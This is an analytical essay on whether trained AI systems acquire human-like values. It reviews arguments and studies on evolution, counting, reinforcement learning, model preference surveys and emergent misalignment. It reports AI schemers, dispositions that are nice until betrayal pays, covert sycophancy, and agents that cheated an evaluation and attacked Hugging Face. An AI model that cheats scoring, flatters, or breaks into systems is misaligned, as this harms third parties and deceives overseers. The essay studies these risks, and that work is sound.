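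The food example supports the third premise, but less strongly than it seems to. Yudkowsky once said that an alien studying human evolution would predict that we would want to eat bear fat with honey and salt flakes. *And it was surprisingly good* describes an informal tasting with colleagues and gives the dish a favourable review. One tasting proves little, but the alien would have been right that humans want sugar, fat and salt, and wrong only about which product we would choose. Someone who also understood taste receptors could have predicted that we would enjoy any harmless molecule that triggered them. So the outcome was hard to predict from the selection pressure alone and easier to predict from the mechanism it produced. Developers can examine the mechanism that training produces in an AI, although they understand it poorly.

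The fourth premise does not follow from the other three. Humans have done very well so far as measured by copies of genes, since there are about eight billion of us despite contraception. Pessimists can reply that this may not last. A civilisation of uploaded people would carry no DNA, so it would be a complete failure by that measure, even if its inhabitants enjoyed it. This is a good reply, but it depends on technology that nobody has built, and it shows only that complete failure is possible, not that it is likely.

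### Would an AI learn kindness?

Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument about kindness. People wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe, and *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the book's supplement, offers a guess about why. Our ancestors needed to predict each other, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as a model of other people's. Imagining what others felt then led them to feel some of it themselves. They argue that an AI cannot take this shortcut because it does not start with a human body or brain, so it has to learn about people from scratch, as beings unlike itself.

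Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we can't simply raise an AI like a child, because upbringing depends on the brains children already have. Accidents of culture also shaped human values. They think the near-abolition of slavery owed much to the Christian belief that souls are equal before God, and they doubt that every intelligent species would have found an equivalent. They would not be shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think an AI that grew up solving artificial problems and predicting human text is much less likely to care.

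This is a reason to think that an AI wouldn't acquire kindness the way humans did, but it might acquire it in another way. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that a robot arm works well without blood. An AI might likewise behave kindly, and care about doing so, without the machinery that makes humans wince at others' pain. One obvious way it could learn kindness is by imitating kind people. But the robot arm works because engineers tested it at lifting things, and it is much harder to test whether an AI that writes kind sentences would be kind once it no longer needed anyone's approval.

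Several critics object to the reliance on analogy. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that nearly every chapter of the book opens with an allegory or tells a fictional story where one would expect evidence. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* says that analogies with evolution made more sense when people had nothing better, and that even poor-quality data on how trained AIs behave in new situations is now more informative. It also objects that evolution has no goals, but this matters less, since one can restate the argument in terms of what selection rewards. The evidence from actual models, which the next section examines, should therefore count for more than analogies. However, it covers only existing systems, and the book is about much more capable ones.

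### Concepts before aims

Carlsmith replies in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that pretraining gives an AI concepts such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early. Developers can therefore reward honesty in a system that already has the concept, whereas natural selection could not have aimed our ancestors' desires at genetic fitness, because no human had that concept until recently. Carlsmith published the paper shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

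Someone can understand a concept without caring about it, as a con artist understands honesty. Carlsmith accepts this and claims only that human concepts are more likely to shape an AI's motives if they are present before the motives form. If a network already represents which answer is honest, training can connect that representation to what the network says with a small adjustment. Creating a bizarre new drive that happened to produce honest answers would require more changes.

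But pretraining also teaches a model what flattery is, what impresses a tired reviewer and what a successful test result looks like. Suppose a user asks whether their business plan is sound, and it isn't. Training strengthens honesty if the judge checks the figures, but flattery if the judge goes by how pleasant the reply is, and the model can learn either just as easily. Concepts learned in pretraining make random aims less likely, but do little to rule out human-sounding substitutes for the intended aims, such as approval, apparent success or finishing the task. The AI in the previous section that judged outcomes by how they looked had an aim of this kind.

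Carlsmith offers some evidence that human concepts guide current models. Researchers who look inside networks often find representations that people can recognise, although they are also more likely to notice and report those. Fairly simple training has produced good behaviour that carries over to somewhat unfamiliar situations. He thinks pessimists treat this evidence unevenly. If they took the threats made by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, as a sign that alignment is hard, they should take the scarcity of similar episodes as a sign that it is easier.

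He nonetheless expects AIs built with current techniques to have importantly strange motives, and some published examples of their private reasoning strike him as creepy and alien. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that value is fragile if AIs have long-term aims. His optimism rests on a different plan, in which developers build AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power. Such an AI could have odd motives and still be safe, just as an image classifier can reliably sort ordinary photographs even though it misclassifies doctored ones that would never fool a person.

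Carlsmith's essay gives much more reason for optimism about a future in which AIs obey humans than about one in which AIs are in charge, though people sometimes cite him as an optimist about AI values. He offers little reason to expect a valuable future if AIs with strange minds stopped obeying humans and took over.

### Counting possible aims

Another argument for alien values relies on counting possible goals rather than on an analogy. In the version that *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes, the premises are that the possible goals of a superintelligence are very numerous and that only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with our survival. The conclusion is that, without a good reason to think training picks out that fraction, we should expect it to miss. The argument is an attempt to derive a forecast of AI's goals from the orthogonality thesis.

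Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue against this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They directly address a version from Carlsmith's earlier work on schemers, AIs that pretend to share their makers' aims so that they can gain power later. In that version, a schemer could have almost any ultimate goal, while an honest AI needs a fairly specific one, so there are "more" ways to be a schemer.

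They reply with a parody of the argument. Suppose a network learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems, each with 19,999 possible answers, and the network in the experiment they cite was trained on 992 of them. About 10 to the power of 430 million functions answer all 992 correctly, and nearly all of those functions give nonsense for the other problems. Counting would therefore lead us to expect a network that had memorised its examples and learned nothing about addition, but real networks do learn to add.

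Networks that fit their training examples perfectly but fail on new cases are not hard to find. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained such networks. Some of them lay close to the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of new cases right. These nearby networks scored below 53% on the same task, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training is evidently much more likely to find some of the networks that fit the data than others.

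According to Belrose and Pope, the underlying mistake is to treat every possibility as equally likely when we have no reason to favour one. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Treating a die's six faces as equally likely gives each a one-in-six chance, but treating every orientation as equally likely suggests that the die should often come to rest on a corner. We can even give any event a 50% chance by saying that it will either happen or not.

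The parody succeeds against the bare counting argument, so anyone who wants to predict alien aims now has to say what training favours. But it offers less reassurance about the values AI will end up with. The addition network learned from examples that all followed the one correct rule. An AI that learns from human judges gets data that fit "be helpful" and "appear helpful" almost equally well, and sometimes fit the second better. Engineers also learned to avoid memorisation by testing networks on problems left out of training, but they can't test what an AI would do with a real opportunity to take over the world.

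Belrose and Pope object more fundamentally that an AI may have no hidden "true goal" to be wrong about. They see goals as a convenient description of behaviour. When a frog snaps at a fly, no fact determines whether it is aiming at flies or at small black dots, and in a pond full of flies it makes no difference. To succeed, training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. But a long-run future shaped by AI would consist almost entirely of situations that nobody trained for, where the difference between flies and dots could matter a great deal.

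In one of their examples, a hospital's planning system generates possible plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to cause a lawsuit. They say that if it searches through more and more plans, it will find ones that exploit quirks in the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate, rather than start blackmailing the management. This is reassuring about the risk of a cunning AI seizing power, but not about value, because a hospital that only cleans is useless, and so would be a galaxy run on the same principle.

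### Learning from rewards instead of people

Byrnes agrees with the optimists about most existing language models but disagrees about what comes next. When a language model writes something skilful, he thinks it is mainly because a human would have written it in similar circumstances. In pretraining, seeing that people write a certain word in a certain context directly causes the model to write it there too, without the model wanting anything. Humans, by contrast, imitate when they want to. If someone you admire takes up skateboarding, you may take it up as well, but you probably won't if it's someone you despise.

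Suppose an agent that learned its aims from rewards sees Ahmed stand in a queue and then eat ice cream. It learns that queuing leads to ice cream, and it may learn a lot about Ahmed's wishes, but none of this makes it want Ahmed to be happy. Most people, by contrast, have innate social drives that make them want to help when Ahmed looks sad. Byrnes regards these drives as a special feature of humans and thinks an AI without them would, by default, treat us as just another mechanism to exploit.

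Reinforcement learning can be gentle or strong. Byrnes calls training for character a "gentle thumb on the scale", and the formula given earlier shows why its effect is limited. Suppose that after pretraining, 30% of a model's possible dispositions are nice and stay nice, 1% are treacherous, meaning nice until betrayal benefits them, and 69% are grumpy or incoherent. Judges who see only nice behaviour reward the first two groups equally, so their ratio stays at 30 to 1 while the rest disappear. Task training rewards success, so the treacherous share can grow if those dispositions succeed a little more often, perhaps because they are more willing to cheat. The table uses invented numbers and assumes 50 rounds of task training, with a treacherous disposition gaining 10% on a nice one in each round.

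| Stage | Stays nice | Nice until betrayal pays | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 30% | 1% | 69% |
| After training for character | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| After task training | 20% | 80% | 0% |

With an advantage of 1% per round, the treacherous share would reach only about 5%, and it would shrink if developers reliably caught and penalised cheating. So the argument depends on how often training rewards ruthless behaviour. Byrnes expects better-designed tasks to reduce the advantage but doesn't know whether anyone can eliminate it.

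He gives a rough example of how much each stage contributes to ability. The probability of a correct proof of a hard theorem might be 10^−50 in an untrained network, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training for character and 30% after task training. Pretraining accounts for about 156 of the 164 doublings in that probability. This supports his view that language models are mainly imitators, but it doesn't follow that their aims are 95% settled by the end of pretraining. The last eight doublings raise the probability 300-fold, and if human writing supplied both a nasty character and a pleasant one, a 300-fold preference for the nasty one is more than enough for training to select it.

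Byrnes most fears a kind of AI that does not yet exist, which would learn as brains do, from experience and rewards, with no stage of imitation. If its reward punished bad behaviour only when someone noticed, it would learn to avoid getting caught. Even so, he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. He thinks a superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as the results. It might, for instance, arrange a long period of reflection about the future and then defer to the conclusion. Such an AI could produce a good future without starting with exactly the right values.

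### The growing share of reinforcement learning

Language models have been moving toward more reinforcement learning, the direction that worries Byrnes. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, by the philosopher Toby Ord for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of pretraining, when OpenAI scaled up pretraining about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Since then, companies have put much more effort into reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model. In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, still found that companies generally spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. The firm's later report, *RL Environments and RL for Science*, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, and attributes 18 months of improvement to the later stages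 of training alone.

How far this has gone is uncertain. The marketing agency Digital Applied claims in *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) that the software company Cursor used more computing power on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used on pretraining the base model, and that the same is now true across the leading companies. The second claim is hard to check because there is little public data on how reinforcement learning scales, as Epoch AI points out in *How persistent is the inference cost burden*.

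Computing power is also a poor measure of influence on values. Pretraining gives the network something to learn from every word, while reinforcement learning may give it a single score for an attempt thousands of words long. Much of the computing power in reinforcement learning goes into generating these attempts, and comparatively little into changing the network. In July 2026, in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes still held that language models do not primarily choose their actions through reinforcement learning and search. But the amount of learning matters less than what it favours, and the 300-fold example showed that a little selection can have a large effect.

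Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that a superintelligence would differ systematically from today's language models even if it came out of the same research. A commenter on the post suggests an optimist would reply that reinforcement learning might make a language model pursue goals with determination, but that its goals would still be human-like because it started by imitating humans. Nobody has ruled this out. Still, training on scores for mathematics and programming gives an AI no reason to want friendship, humour or beauty. If it wants these things, that desire must have come from human writing or character training, and task training can at best leave it unchanged.

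The case for expecting AI to have human-like values therefore weakens as training relies more on rewards for success, and it weakens further if developers no longer start with human text. Carlsmith's argument requires a stage at which an AI learns our concepts before it has aims of its own. The brain-like system Byrnes expects would have aims from the beginning, and would learn about honesty the way it learned about Ahmed's queue, as a fact about the people around it.

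## What do today's AI systems show about the values they acquire?

Training could leave an AI with values it learned from people, with a substitute for them, such as seeking approval or a high score, or with aims nobody would recognise. Researchers have looked for signs of each in existing language models by analysing real conversations, having models choose between outcomes, giving them surveys written for people, and investigating an attack by AI agents on another company.

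### Values in everyday conversations

Anthropic trains its Claude models to be helpful, honest and harmless. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied which values Claude expresses in practice. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement as well as facts. They then used a Claude model to read each conversation and list the considerations that seemed to guide the reply. For example, if a user complained that their job didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the model might record "personal agency".

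The list contained 3,307 values, but a few were far more common than the rest. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and professionalism in 22.9%, followed by transparency, clarity and thoroughness. The users' stated values were more varied, and the most common, authenticity, appeared in only 3.8%. Claude supported users' values about eight times as often as it resisted them. It resisted most strongly when people wanted something harmful or unethical, and when they wanted to deceive, it tended to appeal to honesty. Values such as "dominance" and "amorality" were very rare, and some of those cases seemed to involve users who had bypassed the model's safeguards.

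Claude therefore behaves roughly as Anthropic intended, which is some evidence against the fear that training produces bizarre aims. But professionalism and clarity are ways of doing a job well, and watching someone do a job well tells us little about what they want from life. Huang and colleagues define a value as any consideration that appears to shape a reply, and they make no claim about what the model wants for its own sake. When Claude supported a user, they found, it repeated one of the user's own values about a fifth of the time, and they leave open whether this was responsiveness or flattery. We therefore can't tell from the study whether Claude cares about people or has only learned to please them.

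### Do models have a consistent ranking of outcomes?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two possible outcomes they would prefer, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, because some models favour whichever option comes first.

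They then looked for a single set of scores that would explain the choices. In their method, each outcome x has an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap equal to the square root in the denominator gives about 84%. If scores fitted to some of the choices also predict the others, the model is choosing as though it had a consistent ranking.

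Larger models fitted this pattern better. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. More capable models also had more similar rankings. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text. If they are right, the similarity supports the view that AI values come largely from human writing, although companies also use similar methods in later training.

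More capable models generally gave reassuringly low scores to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, though a few did not. Other rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to have their preferences changed.

The researchers calculated these exchange rates from fitted curves, without asking GPT-4o to trade ten Americans for one Japanese person. For each nationality, they fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where U is the score the model gives to saving N lives. They then worked out how many lives of one nationality would have the same score as one life of another. If both curves have the same a, the rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b.

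As an invented example, suppose d is 0.46. The exchange rate is then about 1.6 lives to one if a is 1, but about ten to one if a is 0.2. A small bias can therefore look enormous when a model's choices depend little on how many lives are at stake.

The logarithmic curve fits answers about modest quantities, which is very weak evidence about how an AI would value galaxies. If the curve did hold at that scale, it would matter for the long-run future. Each doubling would add the same amount of value, so an AI that followed the curve would care much less about its billionth galaxy than a paperclip maximiser would.

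### Objections to the rankings

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and a smaller version of it would give similar rankings when the questions were translated, reworded, given typing errors or placed after long passages of computer code. The rankings stayed much the same, but the models still had to choose one of the options in every check.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested GPT-4o on the same countries without forcing it to choose between them. The model could answer on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and it chose the middle for every pair. When the researchers removed that option, a hierarchy of nationalities returned, which suggests that the hierarchy may be mostly a way of breaking ties. A defender of the original result could reply that "no preference" is just the polite answer, and Mazeika and colleagues do note that GPT-4o may deny such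 biases when asked outright. The experiment can't show which answer is closer to what the model would do if lives depended on it.

Indifference seems to be common among AI models. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended on the circumstances. When asked for their stated preferences, the models gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. Forcing a model to choose hides this and makes it look more opinionated than it is.

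Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested consistency in another way. Someone who prefers a week's holiday to a new bicycle should still choose the holiday if it becomes two weeks. The researchers took 100 of the original outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it chose each better version at least as often as the worse ones.

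| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one, which counts against the idea that consistency simply increases with size. The test is strict because a single small dip across the seven versions is a failure, but it is also lenient because a model passes if it rejects all seven every time.

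A model that reverses its preferences this often is unlikely to remake the world to serve one slightly wrong aim, so the extreme optimiser in the fragility argument is a poor description of current models. That may change. Reasoning made every version of GPT-5.4 more consistent, and Ajayi and colleagues hope to use their test to train models to be even more consistent.

### Do these preferences affect behaviour?

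People usually work harder when their work raises money for a charity they care about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for the same effect in seven models. They first confirmed that the models had consistent rankings of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting various policies. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, translations and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. The prompt told them that if they won, a sponsor would fund an outcome they had ranked either high or low. A panel of other AI models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake for each piece.

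If the rewards made no difference, each side would win half the time.

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome v. low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" v. "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Extra encouragement to do well v. none | 76.8% |
| Harmful cause v. no cause | 40.5% |

The models did better work when urged to, but not when promised an outcome they claimed to prefer. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but they had no more reason to believe in the harmful causes, which made their work worse even after the researchers removed outright refusals. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose. So in this experiment, a value that developers had deliberately instilled affected behaviour, while the models' odd rankings of countries and religions did not. This is fairly good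 evidence that the most alarming findings of Mazeika and colleagues are about how models answer a certain kind of question.

Not all the results are so reassuring. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. Some choices were between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, and others between two Quora questions or two pieces of professional work.

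All 20 models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Converted to probabilities, the reported scores imply that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy". It wouldn't be visible in any single reply, because the flattery lies in which questions the model prefers to answer. The models would choose questions where they could be especially helpful about 76% of the time, and questions where an answer might do harm about 33% of the time. Their avoidance of unwelcome truths was stronger than either of these tendencies, although the models differed somewhat on which questions had which features. This avoidance is the clearest sign in these studies that training for approval can produce an aim close to the intended one but different from it.

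Models also seemed to dislike tedium. They chose the shorter version of a task more often when it involved alphabetising words or converting temperatures than when it involved inventing metaphors, and the difference was larger in more capable models. Yudkowsky used boredom as his example of a human value that other minds would probably lack, so this is weak evidence that models inherit human values. It is weak because models may have learned from human writing that people complain about such chores, or they may choose shorter lists to avoid mistakes, and because avoiding a chore is different from wanting a varied universe.

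The models' strongest preference was for questions that Wang and colleagues call "leisure". To make these, they let models write freely, then used an AI to write questions that would produce similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these questions to any category of question that people had asked. Some of this may be a preference for good writing, since the models generally favoured well-written questions and an AI had written these.

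Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of the preferences they found, including the dislike of tedium and a widespread reluctance to do real-estate work. Pessimists expect training to leave such unplanned tastes. But so far the tastes are mild and easy to understand, and the reluctance to do real-estate work would matter in the long run only if an AI organised a great deal around it.

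### How do models compare with people?

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their moral, social and political views. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared about 95,000 of its respondents with 106 language models, each of which answered 150,000 questions. It placed all the answers on ten scales from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, including power, tradition, benevolence and stimulation (the desire for novelty and challenge).

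On this measure, the average distance between people is 0.527. The researchers sorted the human respondents into five types. The rarest type, about one in ten respondents, scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction, and is 0.691 from the human average.

| Model | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.643 |
| GPT-4o | 0.952 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 |
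| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.079 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 |

Most leading models were further from the average than the rarest human type, and they resembled that type more than any other. Zhang and colleagues think training amplifies the values that people describe most favourably. The models' answers also varied little. In a sample of 21 models, 11 gave answers that varied less than those of the least varied national group of people.

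The results don't show models becoming steadily more or less human. Answers became more concentrated from GPT-2 to GPT-5, but distance from the human reference point shows no clear trend across GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Training models to follow instructions moved Alibaba's Qwen models almost directly towards that point. It moved Meta's early Llama models in a rather different direction, though the difference was smaller for later ones. The training method seems to matter more than the model's size or age.

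Being far from the human average isn't necessarily bad, since a saint would be far from it too. A more serious problem is that a survey about human values can reveal an unusual mixture of those values but not alien ones. An AI that wanted nothing but paperclips would still have to say how much it valued tradition, and its answers would place it somewhere on the map of human values.

The exact positions are also unreliable. *Randomness, Not Representation* found that reversing the order of the options in a similar survey, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models represented the cultures of many countries, but their answers all clustered near the middle of nearly every scale, unlike the real national figures. Whether models appear at the edge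 of human values or in the middle therefore depends partly on the questions.

The lack of variety is a more consistent result, and it fits the growing similarity that Mazeika and colleagues observed between models' rankings. It matters because a civilisation in which one or a few models made the important choices might lose much of the diversity of human life, even if each choice seemed reasonable.

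Models can nonetheless be very good at judging what people want. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life in each pair they would prefer for themselves. The lives differed in such things as income, lifespan and working conditions. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

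GPT-5.4 could produce this result without sharing anyone's preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first of two lives. A model that always picks the majority's favourite will agree with a random person 70% of the time, but two random people will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The study is strong evidence that the model has learned what Americans want, but much weaker evidence that the model wants the same things, since it has no lifespan or salary of its own to care about.

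### Narrow training can change a model's whole character

In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues gave models extra training on examples of insecure computer code. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Betley and colleagues called this much broader misalignment "emergent misalignment".

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews later findings. The altered models can still refuse directly harmful requests, so the extra training does more than switch off their safeguards. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports has the same effect as training on insecure code, and the effect appears in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families of models. A very small addition to the network can be enough to produce it.

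A common explanation is that the extra training selects a different character, or persona, from those the model learned in pretraining. Ajayi and colleagues summarise research supporting this, including evidence that personas correspond to stable patterns inside the network and not only to surface behaviour.

A hypothetical case shows how a few narrow training examples could have such a broad effect. Suppose a model acts as a conscientious assistant with 99% probability and as a malicious one with 1% probability. The conscientious assistant writes insecure code 5% of the time, by accident, and the malicious one does so 50% of the time. Each insecure example the model is trained on makes the malicious character ten times more likely relative to the conscientious one. After three examples, the malicious character's probability has risen from 1% to 91%, and the model also takes on that character's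 opinions about power and society. But a careless programmer would also write insecure code, so this explanation is incomplete without a reason why training so often selects the malicious character.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow training did broad but uneven damage to the model's behaviour. Activity inside the network before that training could help predict which questions the model would later answer badly. This is some evidence that the training brought out something the model had already learned.

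If the persona explanation is right, emergent misalignment is moderately good evidence that models get their values from human writing. This offers little comfort, because human writing contains villains as well as decent people. A future run by a character who enjoyed cruelty would have recognisably human values and could be far worse than one full of paperclips. The experiments also show that a little training can replace one character with another, at least in the models tested.

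### What did the agents in the Hugging Face attack want?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

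According to a summary by Greenblatt, the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 took part in the attack. The investigators inferred that the agents' motive was to understand how the scoring program worked.

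Wanting to know how one will be marked is a familiar human motive. Students study old exam papers, and some cheat. But very few students would join hundreds of others in breaking into a company to learn about the marking, so the motive was much stronger here than it usually is in people.

It is also an intermediate aim, and several final aims could explain it. The agents might have wanted a high score for its own sake, or wanted to complete the task and seen the score as proof that they had. Or they might have been acting the way they thought skilled hackers would in a competition. A commenter on an investigator's personal account, which first appeared on Planned Obsolescence, suggested the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task.

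The attack therefore fits better with the concern that training on success teaches an AI to value success itself, with too little regard for anything else. It doesn't show that the agents wanted something no human could understand. But a familiar motive can still be harmful. If an AI with control of the world wanted only a high score, the result would be worth no more than a world full of paperclips.

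The evidence for this interpretation is only moderate. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the record of what the agents did and thought is not entirely reliable. The source of the motive is also unclear. According to The Decoder, one question METR wants independent investigators to examine after such incidents is whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the behaviour. If they did, developers might be able to remove the motive by changing the rewards, though the problem would be harder to fix if the motive also appeared without such rewards.

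The attack also makes good behaviour in other tests less reassuring. A model that searches for how it is scored might also detect when researchers are testing its values and give the answers they hope to see. Surveys and forced choices are especially vulnerable to this. Anthropic's study is less vulnerable because it used conversations with ordinary users, but those users did not offer Claude control over anything important.

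Most of the models in these studies chose between questions, wrote essays or gave advice, and none had the power to remake the world. A model whose values left out one human good, like the AI in the three-goods example, could have done well in every study, because the harm from such a gap may come only later.

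## Would human descendants keep recognisably human values?

Studies of AI models can compare them only with people alive today, but in ten thousand years the world might be run by those people's descendants. If those descendants want very different things from us, a future shaped by them loses much of its advantage over one shaped by AI, however strange the AIs are. Past changes in human values are the obvious place to look for clues.

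### What has changed and what recurs

Slavery was normal for most of recorded history. Britain abolished it in most of its empire in the 1830s, Brazil in 1888 and Mauritania only in 1981, and no government openly defends it now. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, but Switzerland did not do so in national elections until 1971. Roman generals celebrated victories by parading their captives through the streets, whereas a government that invades its neighbour today usually claims to be defending itself. Hardly anyone still worships the gods to whom the Greeks sacrificed cattle.

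Some values have changed within a lifetime. In Gallup polls, Americans' approval of marriage between black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. The share who said they would vote for a qualified woman as president rose from a third in 1937 to more than nine in ten in recent polls.

Other values are found almost everywhere. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared how people rank Schwartz's ten basic values, using broadly representative samples from 13 countries, schoolteachers from 56 countries and students from 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) generally ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.8 or higher with the overall ranking (1 would be a perfect match).

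Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) found even more agreement in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* They searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours, deferring to superiors and respecting other people's property. All but one of the 962 judgements were favourable.

This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because values that recur everywhere are compatible with practices that now horrify us. A slave-owning society, for example, can value both deference and property. These studies also compare places more than periods. The teachers Schwartz and Bardi surveyed all lived in modern countries with schools, so their agreement is little evidence of how values might change over another four hundred generations.

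Countries do not seem to be converging on a single set of values. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Jackson and Medvedev used World Values Survey data collected from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and found that national values had moved further apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression. Forty years is less than two generations, but trade and communication grew rapidly in that time, and one might have expected them to bring values closer together.

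How much values have changed also depends on how abstractly we describe them. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation about AI in which Katja Grace suggests to Hanson that people's means have changed a lot, while a core of values, such as experiencing happiness, has changed much less. Hanson replies that ancient people didn't care much about happiness, compared with us. He adds that someone may value a particular song, hip hop, music, or anything as complex and difficult as music, and that he knows of no principle for deciding which of these should last.

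Most of the songs our ancestors loved have disappeared, but people still make music. A future could lose every existing kind of music and still be recognisably valuable if people today would be glad to see what replaced it. But the description of what has to survive can't be too abstract. If it were only "agents getting what they want", a galaxy turned into paperclips by an agent whose only goal was to make them would count as valuable.

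### Hanson's argument that the case against AI proves too much

Hanson thinks that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future, which people are now picturing vividly for once. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he makes three assumptions:

1. Humans are culturally very plastic.
2. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed greatly, at a rate that roughly follows technological and economic change.
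3. Technological and economic change will probably become more than 50 times faster in the next century or so.

It follows that our descendants will soon have very different values even without AI, so they will be "unaligned" too. If the change is fast enough, they will be alive at the same time as us and more powerful than we are.

Hanson had made a similar argument a decade earlier, in a reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon reproduced in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*. Muehlhauser and Salamon had warned that machines superior to us at manufacturing, science and strategy would have no need to bargain with us and might incidentally destroy what we value. Hanson replaced "machines" with "descendants" in their warning and argued that the concern was just as valid. He argued that older generations have always disliked some of the values of the younger, more powerful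 generations that follow them, and that faster change makes the conflict worse.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Hanson objects that nothing in the book's argument is specific to AI. As he reads it, the argument is that a trained mind's aims are unpredictable, that most things it could want involve killing us, and that joy and other valuable states of mind are too rare to arise by luck. He argues that selection and culture will change our descendants too, and that they will also live in conditions unlike those that shaped them.

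To show how far the reasoning goes, Hanson divides all changed future creatures into a small group, "us", and a big group, "them". By that reasoning, they will kill us, because we can't predict what they will want and they will be stronger. The argument applies however we draw the line between the groups. Hanson asks who would care, since neither group would feel any joy by then.

Few people believe this about their own descendants, so Hanson concludes that something is wrong with the argument. He suggests three possible reasons: joy may be common among minds, we may be able to partly predict what a mind will want later from its past selection or training, and people may be able to keep influencing their successors for a long time instead of having to get everything right at the start.

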